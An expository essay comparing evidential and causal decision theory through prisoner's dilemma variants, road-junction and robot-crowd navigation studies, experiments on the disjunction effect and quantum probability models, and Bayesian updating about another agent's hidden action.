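Under evidential decision theory, the agent conditions on its own action, treating it as evidence about the other agent. If the agent cooperates, the other also cooperates with probability q, so cooperating has an expected value of 2q. Defecting gives 1 if the other matches and 3 if it doesn't, for an expected value of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when 2q > 3 − 2q, or q > 0.75. At q = 0.9, the expected value is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

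Under causal decision theory, the agent instead treats its action as an intervention. It imagines setting the action and letting only the effects of that action change. Nothing the agent does in its room affects the other room, so the agent uses the same probability p that the other cooperates, whichever action it is considering. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so the choice does not depend on q.

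For a causal theorist, the independence premise requires only that the agent's choice have no effect on the other agent's, while an evidential theorist also requires that it carry no information about the other agent's choice.

A high matching rate among past players does not establish a high q. Suppose 95% of people defect in this game and strangers choose independently. Two strangers then make the same choice 90.5% of the time, yet a player learns nothing about the other by cooperating. The evidential calculation depends on two probabilities: that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates, and that the other cooperates if the agent defects. With these payoffs, the evidential theorist cooperates only if the first exceeds the second by more than one half. For the strangers, both are 5%, so the evidential theorist defects as well.

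*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* argues for cooperating with a near-copy who differs only in the colour of their shoes. The dependence between the two choices weakens as the other agent becomes less similar. It also varies by decision, since two people might think alike about this dilemma and differently about everything else. A difference in shoe colour would hardly lower q, but it is much harder to say how far a different upbringing would. That matters to an evidential theorist, who should cooperate only if q is above 0.75. For most pairs of strangers the dependence is probably too weak, in which case both theories recommend defecting.

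At the junction, similarity between the drivers is a reason for caution. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the hidden car goes, which makes proceeding worth 4.5. If the two drivers think alike, deciding to proceed is a sign that the hidden driver is also inclined to go. If that raises the probability from 5% to 8%, an evidential driver would value proceeding at 10 − 110 × 0.08 = 1.2 and stop. A causal driver would keep the estimate at 5% and proceed.

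### What to hold fixed

The causal theorist's best argument is that the agent cannot affect the other agent's choice. A friend who could see into the other room and wanted the agent to do well would hope that the agent defects, whatever the other agent was doing. Defecting gets the agent 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. The agent knows what the friend would hope for without being told, so cooperating seems perverse.

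An evidential theorist can reply that the friend has information the agent lacks. If the friend passed it on, the evidential theorist would defect too, because the agent's own choice would then reveal nothing more. Until then, the agent has to go by its own evidence, which favours cooperating at q = 0.9. This reply has the awkward consequence that the agent should give up as much as 0.6 of its expected payoff to keep the friend quiet, even though the information is free and true. An agent that expects to defect once it hears from the friend should expect 1.2, assuming q stays at 0.9, while an agent that hears nothing can cooperate and expect 1.8.

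The best argument for the evidential view is based on results. Among agents who each face a near-copy at q = 0.9, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2. If causal decision theory is the right way to pursue good outcomes, its followers should not end up with lower payoffs.

Causal theorists answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners. Most cooperators met another cooperator, and each of these would have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting. They say a fair comparison holds the partner's action fixed, in which case defecting always yields 1 more. Evidential theorists object that this comparison relies on pairs that hardly ever occur, since by hypothesis a defector's near-copy rarely cooperates. The payoffs can't settle the dispute, because the two sides agree about them and disagree about what to hold fixed.

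A medical example seems to favour causal decision theory. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, though giving up would not remove it. Evidential decision theory appears to recommend abstaining, which most people find absurd.

Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the gene works through a craving that the person can notice. Once the person knows about the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the gene, so the evidential theorist can smoke. But the same reply weakens the case for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent may notice that it is inclined to cooperate, and that inclination may already contain all the evidence about the other agent. Defecting at the last moment would then be no evidence that the other agent will defect. The case for cooperating holds only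 if the other agent would probably make the same last-moment switch, as an exact copy would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory partly to solve this problem. Their agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. It cooperates with an exact copy because both run the procedure, and it smokes because the gene does not run it. The theory is harder to apply to two people who merely think alike, because that requires deciding when two different minds count as running the same procedure.

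### Plans that unfold over time

Conditioning and intervening also give different answers in ordinary traffic, where each driver reacts to the other several times. Suppose drivers in recorded traffic often edge into a roundabout in front of an approaching car, which yields 70% of the time and otherwise passes. The entering drivers watch the other car, continue if it yields, and brake if it doesn't.

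Suppose a robot car considers the plan "nose in and carry on". In every recording that contains this path, the other car yielded, so a predictor that conditions on the path gives a 100% chance of yielding. But if the robot carries on whatever the other car does, the other car will still pass 30% of the time. With the payoffs from the crossing example, the plan appears to be worth 10, but its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23.

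Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, use these percentages to illustrate a flaw in how engineers were training such predictors. Conditioning on a whole planned path treats the other driver as though someone had informed them of it in advance. A real driver sees the plan one moment at a time. If r is the robot's path and h is the human driver's, the prediction under intervention is a product with one factor for each time step t:

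P(h | do(r)) = Π P(hₜ | h₀ … hₜ₋₁, r₀ … rₜ₋₁)

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. Each factor conditions only on what has already happened. In the conditional prediction, P(h | r), the last steps of the robot's path can also affect the prediction of the human's first steps.

Tang and colleagues measured the difference in a simple simulation. Two cars drive towards the point where their paths cross, each starting 15 metres away. The human's car starts at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. The human has priority as long as their car would reach the point first if both kept their present speeds. At the start, the human is 1.9 seconds away and the robot is 3 seconds away. The robot plans to accelerate hard, by 5 metres per second every second, until it reaches 10 metres per second. If the human held a steady 8, priority would pass to the robot only after about 0.8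 seconds, when both cars were less than 10 metres from the point.

Tang and colleagues drew the distributions from 10,000 simulation trials. Conditioning on the robot's path predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield or braked much later than predicted, and some trials ended in a collision. They had assumed that both cars in the reference traffic follow the human rules, under which a car would speed up like this only if the other had already slowed down. Conditioning therefore gives most weight to the trials in which the human happened to brake early.

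The same flaw turned up in Trajectron++, a neural network trained on real driving that forecasts the movements of nearby road users and can take a car's planned path as an input. Tang and colleagues cut a six-second plan into three two-second segments and measured how much each improved the forecast for the first two seconds. They used Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every combination of the other parts. Nobody can react to a movement that has not happened yet, so the second and third segments should contribute nothing.

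The two later segments of the car's plan reduced the error in the final predicted position by an average of 0.012 and 0.011, compared with 0.033 for the first segment. When Tang and colleagues stopped the later plan from influencing the early forecast, both of these contributions fell to zero. The effect varies widely around these averages. In most traffic, one car's plan barely affects another's movements, so the effect matters mainly in a minority of close encounters.

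The flawed network scores better on ordinary accuracy tests. On a measure of how much probability a forecast gives to what happened, the original network did 13.4% better than a version that never saw the plan, and the corrected network only 4.8% better. The recorded driver was reacting to the other cars, so the driver's later movements reveal what those cars did earlier. A planner can't exploit this, because it must choose its path before the others have moved. Tang and colleagues propose comparing a predictor's accuracy only after it has shown near-zero contributions from later segments.

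A forecast should at least pass that check, but it could still be wrong for an aggressive plan that few recorded drivers tried. Tang and colleagues didn't run road tests to measure how many accidents the flaw would cause.

The result doesn't refute evidential decision theory, because the mistake is to condition on the path without also conditioning on why the driver took it. An evidential planner that knows it will carry on regardless also knows it differs from the recorded drivers, who looked first. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence about what will happen to it, and a careful planner would predict the same 30% chance that the other car passes.

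### Hidden common causes

The payoffs can also depend on why the other agent acts as it does. Suppose the hidden driver can see approaching lorries that the first driver can't. A lorry is coming 10% of the time, and the hidden driver always waits for it. When the road is clear, the hidden driver goes 90% of the time.

If the first driver learns that the other car is waiting, the probability of a lorry rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%. Proceeding into the lorry's path is worth −100, so proceeding is now worth about −48 rather than the 10 in the payoff table. If a barrier had forced the other car to wait, its waiting would be no evidence of a lorry, so the chance of one would still be 10% and proceeding would be worth −1. The lorry is a hidden common cause because it affects both the other driver's action and the outcome of the first driver's action.

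The dominance argument assumes that the payoffs in each case are correct, and hidden common causes make this premise false. Payoffs that an analyst has averaged over past games, or measured by fixing everyone's actions, leave out whatever the players' private information reveals.

Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, build this into games with many rounds. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two friends are repeatedly caught and questioned separately. Circumstances that the friends never see, such as the strength of the evidence and the mood of the judge, affect both what each friend feels inclined to do and what happens to them. But each friend can notice their own inclination before acting.

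The game has two versions. In one, the friends' intuitions are good, and if both follow them, each averages 0 per round. In the other, their intuitions are exactly backwards, and following them gives each about −2.4. A player who ignores intuition and always picks a fixed action cannot tell the versions apart, and if both players always defect, each gets −1.9 in either version. If their intuitions are backwards, the friends can still average 0 if both do the opposite of what they feel like doing. Maiti and Bareinboim use the term "counterfactual policy" for noticing an inclination and then deciding whether to follow it.

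They also prove that such pairs of versions exist for every game of this general type in which some player has at least two actions. The versions look identical to players who ignore their intuitions, but intuitive play does worse than Nash equilibrium in one and better in the other, by a margin that can be arbitrarily large. This shows how much an ordinary model of a game can leave out, but not how much it usually leaves out.

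In a simulation of the repeated dilemma, a learning program that never observed its opponent's inclinations worked out the hidden structure from 100,000 practice rounds and then played 10,000 more. Its total stayed near zero, while an opponent that always defected ended at about −23,000 and one that played tit-for-tat, copying the learner's previous move, ended at about −35,000.

The learner needed both players to choose at random throughout the practice rounds, which a real opponent has no reason to do, and it needed the opponent's inclinations to have a detectable effect on the rewards. Maiti and Bareinboim also assume that the hidden factors behind different agents' inclinations are independent of one another. This excludes agents who lean the same way because they share circumstances or have similar minds, so the model can't be used to decide how to act against a near-copy.

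### When a planner assumes that nobody reacts

A robot that assumes it has no influence on how people move may be unable to cross a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. The robot predicts where each person might walk, as if it weren't there, and looks for a route that avoids all of those places. In a dense enough crowd no such route exists, so the robot stops or makes a long detour, although people would have let it through. Overestimating its influence is also a problem, because the robot may drive into someone it expected to move aside.

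To get through a dense crowd, a robot may have to account for how people react to it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman describes several people walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. Even if the robot knew exactly where each of them would walk if left undisturbed, it would find no gap between them. A gap opens only because people move aside when something comes towards them.

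LCDT, a proposal from AI safety research, deliberately makes the same assumption. Its agent plans as if its choice could not affect any other agent's decision, which is meant to remove the incentive for deception. But *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* concedes that such an agent can't ask a human to open a door.

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, the robot's included. The model starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path and another over the robot's. It then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment:

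1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets how much room people like to keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers are in the same place, about 0.4 when they are h apart, and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. Combinations in which people collide become very improbable, and those in which people make room for each other remain probable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes one step along its own path in that combination, then looks again and recalculates.

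Trautman first tried this on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, he gave the planners the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through a crowd. In all ten, the joint planner found a shorter path than the planner that assumed no reaction, by about 8% on average. Because the people in the video had made room for a pedestrian and not a robot, the runs show that the planner can anticipate a gap, but not whether people would make one for a robot.

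In a later live trial, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) sent a robot across six metres of a busy Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, collecting 488 runs over about three months. They counted a run as unsafe, and an operator stopped the robot, if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. They tested two versions of the joint planner, one of which also estimated which food counter each person was heading for.

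| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes that people don't react | 126 | 63% |
| Joint avoidance | 89 | 28% |
| Joint avoidance, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

Trautman and colleagues say the first planner failed because it "believes itself invisible". It kept trying to creep along the walls to stay out of everyone's way, but couldn't steer precisely enough. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed whenever a collision looked likely, was always safe but couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators with a remote control did better than all the planners.

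The raw percentages overstate the benefit, because the planners didn't face equally dense crowds. The two joint planners made a larger share of their runs when the cafeteria was quiet. Based on their failure rates at each density, about 42% and 32% of their runs would have been unsafe, instead of 28% and 19%, if they had faced the same mix of densities as the planner that expected no reaction. Joint avoidance would still have reduced failures, but by half at most. In the most crowded conditions, with people nearly shoulder to shoulder, all three planners usually failed.

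The crowd's reaction also depended on more than the planner. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run and probably influenced how people moved. A planner's prediction that people will make room for the robot is also right only if they have seen it. People hardly noticed the first version, so the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Joint prediction also brings back some of the problem that Tang and colleagues identified. The planner picks the most probable combination of whole paths, so a person's predicted first step can already allow for where the robot will be several seconds later. In effect, the planner chooses how the crowd will cooperate as well as its own route. As with other slow robots, observing the crowd again after every step limits the effect of this error.

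Trautman himself later criticised the approach. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (2020), he and Karankumar Patel write that very little is known about what form the avoidance factor should take. The constant h fixes in advance how readily everyone gives way, although some people are stubborn and others accommodating. Trautman and Patel derive a replacement from each person's predicted variability, with no constant to tune. In 181 tests on recorded crowds, the new planner came within 21 centimetres of someone in 5% of runs. An older method that chose the best of 100,000 random combinations of paths did so in 17%, and the pedestrians whom the new planner replaced never did.

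That older method had caused no collisions in a popular crowd simulator. Trautman and Patel attribute this to the simulated people, who get out of the way too readily and so make an aggressive robot look safe. People in recordings, by contrast, never respond to the robot. Trautman and Patel therefore treat a failure on recorded crowds as good evidence against a planner, but a success as little evidence that it would work among people who can react.

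## How people reason about a move they cannot see

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested whether people follow the dominance argument when they play the prisoner's dilemma. Their participants sometimes chose without knowing the other player's move, and sometimes learned beforehand that the other had defected or had cooperated. One of their games had these payoffs for the participant:

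| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 75 | 25 |
| Player defects | 85 | 30 |

Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. In about a quarter of cases, the same person defected whichever move they knew the other player had made, but cooperated when they didn't know the move. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect.

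Generosity alone doesn't explain the result. A generous player would have good reason to reward someone who had just cooperated, but players who knew the other had cooperated still defected 84% of the time. An agent that studied only how people respond to moves they have seen would predict that at most 16% of them cooperate when they can't see the other player's move, which is less than half the actual rate.

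### What the percentages can show

The usual argument that 37% is too high relies on the law of total probability. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, the player's own chance of cooperating should be a weighted average of the two known cases:

P(cooperate) = q × 0.16 + (1 − q) × 0.03

This comes to 9.5% when q is one half and can never exceed 16%.

*The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2025) identifies a gap in this argument. The 16% is the cooperation rate among players who know that the other has cooperated. The law applies to the rate among players who don't know, in games where the other happens to cooperate. These rates can differ because telling players the other's move is an intervention that can change what they do. A player who would cooperate if told the other had cooperated, but defect if told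 the other had defected, can also cooperate when the move is unknown without being inconsistent, because the sure-thing principle covers only people who would make the same choice in both known cases.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a test that doesn't have this gap. In Shafir and Tversky's data, at most 16% + 3% = 19% of choices came from players who would cooperate after learning at least one of the other player's two possible moves. The other 81% or more came from players who would defect in both cases, so by the sure-thing principle they should also defect when they don't know the move. Cooperation should then be at most 19% when the move is unknown. It was 37%, so at least 18% of the choices broke the principle, which is consistent with the quarter that Shafir and Tversky counted directly.

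### Repeating the experiment

Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, repeated the experiment with 88 students, who earned between $5 and $20 depending on their choices. Each student played six payoff tables three times, once with the other player's move unknown and once with each known move, mixed in with other games. The effect appeared even though these students knew they were playing against a computer, whereas Shafir and Tversky's participants had played against one without knowing it. This makes concern for the other player an even less likely cause. But the unknown version of each table always came first, so students learning to defect during the session could explain part of the difference.

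In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by mixing the three conditions at random over 150 rounds. Their 72 students also cooperated most when the move was unknown, though by a smaller margin.

In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg (2010) looked for conditions that weaken the effect. They gave 33 people some games with awkward payoffs, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32, and some with round ones, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. They then ran the same games with 27 new people and told them that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began.

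The table gives cooperation rates from these experiments and from a 2002 replication by Li and Taplin. The last column is the sum of the two cooperation rates against known moves. Under the sure-thing principle, the rate against an unknown move can't exceed this sum.

| Experiment | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% | 19% |
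| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% | 51% |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 9% | 16% | 34% | 25% |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 12% | 11% | 27% | 23% |
| The same, round payoffs | 6% | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| Moves fixed in advance, awkward payoffs | 7% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Moves fixed in advance, round payoffs | 10% | 16% | 14% | 26% |
| Xin and colleagues | 20% | 30% | 36% | 50% |

People cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's move, except in the row that combines fixed moves with round payoffs. Cooperation clearly exceeded the limit in the original experiment and the 2006 replication. In two of Hristova and Grinberg's rows it exceeded the limit by only 2 to 4 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Some individuals in the other rows may still have broken the principle, but the averages can't show it.

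Hristova and Grinberg conclude that the effect depends largely on how hard the payoffs are to compare. Their participants looked at awkward payoffs for longer, an average of 2.3 seconds against 1.9 for round ones. The participants' choices are weaker evidence. With awkward payoffs, people cooperated significantly more against an unknown move than against either known one, while with round payoffs the gap between 20% and 16% was not significant. This doesn't show that the effect differs between the two sets of payoffs, and 33 people are too few to settle it.

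### Asking for a prediction first

Asking people to predict another player's move can change their own choice, even when they learn nothing about that player. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked some players to make this prediction before choosing and others only to choose. In one prisoner's dilemma, 77.5% of those who only chose cooperated, compared with 55% of those who predicted first. In another with different payoffs, the rates were 62.5% and 42.5%.

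Tesar (2020), in *A quantum model of strategic decision-making explains the disjunction effect*, asked every player to choose a move and to predict the other player's, and varied the order. Of the 77 players who chose first, 65% cooperated, compared with 42% of the 69 who predicted first. The order also seemed to affect the predictions, since 52% of those who chose first expected the other player to cooperate, compared with 39% of those who predicted first. With so few players, though, that gap could be chance. Tesar also found that women and men approached the game quite differently, so the averages may combine two patterns.

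Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's objection doesn't cover these experiments, because nobody learned what the other player had done. But asking a question is also an intervention, since it may prompt someone to think about the other player's move for the first time, and then the two groups differ in how they reached their decisions. Even a question about a different game can have an effect. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to promise cooperation to one computer player and then played against another. When the computer players had a reputation for cooperating, people cooperated 47% of the time just after the question about promising and 40% of the time in games without that question.

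Predicting can also raise cooperation. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied a game in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. If the first player defects, both get 10. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate, which gives both 14, or defect, which gives the second player 17 and the first 7.

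When the experimenters asked first movers nothing beforehand, 28% cooperated. The rate was 55% among first movers who had predicted how many of the nine other people in the session would cooperate as second movers, and 57% among those the experimenters had told the true number.

The payoffs explain why the direction changed. If the second player cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 14c + 7(1 − c) = 7 + 7c to the first player, which exceeds the 10 from defecting when c is above 3/7, or about 43%. Players predicted on average that 51% of second players would cooperate, so cooperating was a best response to the typical prediction. In Croson's prisoner's dilemmas, defecting was a best response to every prediction. In both cases, making a prediction moved people towards the best response to it. However, Blanco and colleagues found that people's beliefs about second movers leaned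 towards what they themselves would do in that position.

### Having no clear reason to act

Shafir and Tversky's main explanation is that people often don't think through each branch of a decision. A player who knows the other has cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff, and one who knows the other has defected can defect to avoid the lowest. A player who doesn't know the other's move has neither reason clearly in mind and may instead notice that mutual cooperation earns each player 75 and mutual defection only 30.

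Hristova and Grinberg's recordings of eye movements fit this account. People who knew the computer's move largely ignored the payoffs it had ruled out, while the others had to consider the whole table.

Xin and colleagues used response times to fit a model of the decision in which a player starts with a leaning towards one action and accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. Evidence for defecting built up more slowly when players didn't know the other's move than when they knew the other had cooperated or knew the other had defected. The initial leaning towards cooperation was about the same whether the other's move was unknown or the other had cooperated. It was weaker when the other had defected. So knowing that the other has cooperated seems to make people more certain that they should defect without making them feel less cooperative.

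If this explanation is right, the players are making a mistake by their own standards, and it is easy to correct. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, found that people stopped violating the sure-thing principle in related choice problems once they were aware of what they would prefer in each case. One problem was a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Of 98 people, 26 would play again if they knew they had won the first time, and also if they knew they had lost, but not if they didn't yet know the result. Four others had the opposite pattern.

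The gambling result may not be reliable. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a 2021 team couldn't reproduce it. The team did reproduce another of Tversky and Shafir's findings, that people will pay to put off a decision until they learn an outcome that wouldn't change it. Working through both cases is still good advice when there are only two, because it takes little effort.

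### Acting as if one had influence

Shafir and Tversky also suggested that people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, although they know it can't. They called this quasi-magical thinking. It would explain why people cooperate less once they know the other player's move, because there is nothing left to influence.

Evidential reasoning produces the same pattern without any belief in magic. Suppose a player thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability m. With Shafir and Tversky's payoffs, cooperating is worth 75m + 25(1 − m) and defecting is worth 30m + 85(1 − m). Cooperating is better when m is above 4/7, or about 57%, so a modest resemblance between the players is enough. A causal theorist would call cooperating a mistake, but an evidential theorist could defend it on these grounds, though only while the other player's move is unknown.

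This defence works only if the players resemble each other. The students in Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang's experiment knew they were playing against computer programs, and there was no obvious reason for the programs to choose as the students did. The experiments on prediction are also hard to explain this way. Asking players to guess the other's move lowered cooperation by about 20 points. But a player who guesses that the other will defect still doesn't know, so an evidential reasoner should keep treating their own choice as evidence.

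When Hristova and Grinberg told people that the computer had fixed its moves in advance, the disjunction effect shrank or disappeared. We would expect this if some people had felt that they could influence a move not yet made. But the comparison is between two small, separate groups, and even the group that wasn't told about the fixed moves knew that the computer couldn't see their choices.

In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked people how much they valued each outcome and what they expected others to do. He concluded that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is largely irrational, because many people who cooperated knew they would get an outcome they liked less. This is evidence against the view that people cooperate because they prefer the result.

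### Sampling a few outcomes

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, explain the effect as a consequence of limited computation. Their model of a player has purely selfish aims and treats each action as a gamble. The player imagines one possible result of cooperating and one possible result of defecting, then picks whichever action came out ahead. Shafir and Tversky's payoffs allow four such comparisons:

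| Imagined result of cooperating | Imagined result of defecting | Advantage of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 85 | −10 |
| 75 | 30 | 45 |
| 25 | 85 | −60 |
| 25 | 30 | −5 |

If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, all four comparisons are equally probable. But the player is more likely to imagine a comparison with a large difference, because large differences matter most to an estimate of expected utility. If the chance of imagining each comparison is proportional to the size of its difference, the player imagines the one that favours cooperating 45/(10 + 45 + 60 + 5) = 37.5% of the time. The model's exact formula is slightly more complicated but gives almost the same answer, which is very close to the 37% that Shafir and Tversky observed. When the player knows the other's move, only the comparison with a difference of 10 or the one with a difference of 5 is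 possible, so the player defects.

The model also predicts that people who imagine more outcomes will cooperate less. Nobandegani and colleagues assume that people who score higher on intelligence tests imagine more outcomes, and so connect this prediction to a finding that such people cooperate less.

The model fits other results less well. It predicts that a player who is certain of the other's move will never cooperate, but 16% of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated when they knew the other player had. With one sample, the model also can't produce a cooperation rate above 50%, because the comparison that favours cooperating is only as likely as the one between the worst payoff (25) and the best (85), which favours defecting and always has a larger difference. Croson's and Tesar's players cooperated more than 60% of the time when they chose without first predicting the other's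 move.

Nobandegani and colleagues regard the behaviour as a sensible use of limited resources. It is a reasonable way to choose between two separate gambles, but in a prisoner's dilemma a better method requires no more sampling. When the player compares 75 with 30, they imagine the other player cooperating in one case and defecting in the second. A player who imagined a single move by the other player and compared both actions against it would always defect, and would need only one sample.

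### Quantum probability

Some psychologists explain these results with the mathematics of quantum theory. They use it only as a different set of rules for calculating probabilities, and do not claim that quantum physics is involved in how the brain makes decisions.

Tesar's model, the simplest, represents a player's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. Two perpendicular axes stand for expecting the other player to cooperate and expecting them to defect. The arrow's extent along each axis is an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the probability of that expectation. A second pair of axes, rotated from the first, stands for the player's own actions. When the player predicts or learns the other's move, the arrow turns to lie along the matching axis. This changes its angle to the action axes, so the answers can depend on whether the player is asked to predict or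 to act first.

Let a and b be the amplitudes for expecting cooperation and defection, and let u and v be the amplitudes for cooperating given each expectation. A player who hasn't settled on an expectation cooperates with probability

P(cooperate) = (ua + vb)² = (ua)² + (vb)² + 2uavb

The first two terms are the ordinary law of total probability. The last is the interference term, which can be positive or negative. (The full model uses complex numbers, which allow intermediate amounts of interference.)

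Suppose a player is equally likely to expect either move, and cooperates 80% of the time after predicting cooperation and 20% after predicting defection. The first two terms are then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which add up to 0.5. The interference term is 2 × √0.4 × √0.1 = 0.4, so a player who makes no prediction cooperates 90% of the time, more than after either prediction. If one amplitude were negative, the rate would be 10%. Making a prediction removes the interference term, which is how the model explains why asking people to predict changes their choices.

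According to the model, the share of players whose own action matches their prediction should be the same whether they act or predict first. In Tesar's experiment, the share was 64% among those who acted first and 68% among those who predicted first, a difference small enough to be chance. This result is consistent with the model, but with fewer than 150 players, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

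Another prediction is compatible with Tesar's results but fails badly on the original data. Because the action axes are a rotation of the expectation axes, people should cooperate with a known defector exactly as often as they defect against a known cooperator. As Busemeyer, Asano and Lu point out, the two rates in Shafir and Tversky's experiment were 3% and 84%.

More complicated quantum models can avoid this problem, but some are so flexible that a good fit means little. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang's 2006 model comes within three percentage points of each of their three cooperation rates, but it has four adjustable parameters to fit those three rates. A later version by Pothos and Busemeyer has two parameters and predicts cooperation rates of 18% when students know the other player defected, 28% when they know the other player cooperated, and 35% when they don't know the move. The actual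 rates were 9%, 16% and 34%, so the model reproduces the effect but greatly underestimates its size.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue that if the disjunction effect doesn't violate the law of total probability, a main reason for using such models disappears, though they accept that the models may be useful for other reasons. The results of the experiments on prediction still need explaining, but the interference term doesn't explain why people act as they do, or show whether they should. In Pothos and Busemeyer's model, the interference comes from a parameter for "wishful thinking", a tendency to make one's own action and one's belief about the other player agree. If people do think this way, whether they are mistaken depends on how likely the other player is to make the same choice.

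## Inferring a hidden action from its effects

A driver who can't see the hidden car may still be able to hear it. Suppose engine noise reaches the driver with probability 0.8 if the other car goes and 0.2 if it waits, since drivers sometimes rev while waiting. With the 10% chance of going from the crossing example, there are four possible cases:

| | Noise | Silence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
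| Other car goes | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Other car waits | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 |

A driver who hears noise can ignore the silence column. The car goes in 0.08 of the remaining 0.26, so the probability that it goes rises to about 31%. After silence, the probability falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. The same calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 9 that the car goes. Noise is four times as likely from a car that goes as from one that doesn't, so hearing it changes the odds to 4 to 9. Silence is a quarter as likely, so it changes the odds to 1 to 36.

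At 31% the driver should stop, which is worth 2. At 2.7% the driver should proceed, which is worth 10 − 110 × 0.027 ≈ 7.03. Listening first is worth 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 7.03 = 5.72, compared with 2 for the best choice without listening. A driver with a clear view of the side road would average 9.2, so this unreliable clue provides about half the benefit of a clear view.

Listening helps the driver only if what they hear could change their decision. If the hidden car were 30% likely to go, silence would lower the probability to 9.7%, still above the break-even point of 7.3%, so the driver would stop whether or not they heard a car.

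### The general update

The crossing is over after one move, but in longer problems both agents' actions keep changing the world. Let b(s) be the agent's belief that the world was in state s, c its own action, a another agent's candidate action, and o what the agent then observes. Its new belief that the world is in state s′ is

b′(s′) = β Σ b(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, c, a) O(o | s′, c, a), summed over all states s and candidate actions a.

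- b(s) is the probability of the earlier state.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the other agent takes action a in that state. It comes from what the agent believes about the other's policy, and in the crossing it is the 10% or the 90%.
- T is the probability that the two actions together turn state s into state s′.
- O is the probability of observing o if all this happened. For engine noise, it is 0.8 or 0.2.
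- β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After noise, it is 1/0.26.

Each product is the probability of one way things could have gone. Because the formula adds these products across all the candidate actions, the agent doesn't have to decide which action the other agent took. If it wants to know which is most likely, it can add up the products for each action separately and compare the totals.

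An agent without probabilities can use a cruder method, which is to track every state of the world compatible with what it has seen. *Reasoning About Partially Observed Actions* (Nance, Vogel and Amir, 2006) shows how to do this with logic, for example when the agent knows that someone moved an object but not which object or where. The method was tested on Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players can't see each other's pieces. It wouldn't help at the junction, because noise is possible whether the car goes or waits.

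### Why the last action is not enough

If the two drivers will meet again, the first driver should also update π. In the earlier case, 20% of drivers are in a hurry, hurried drivers go 40% of the time and others go 2.5% of the time. If the same two drivers meet every morning, and the hidden one is either always or never in a hurry, noise on the first morning raises the probability that he is in a hurry from 20% to 34%. The probability that he goes the next day therefore rises from 10% to 15%.

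One silent morning lowers the next day's probability to 8.2%, and a second lowers it to 6.7%. Because 6.7% is below the break-even point, on the third morning it would be better to proceed than to stop, even with the windows closed. A driver who worked out only what the other car did each morning would start from 10% every time.

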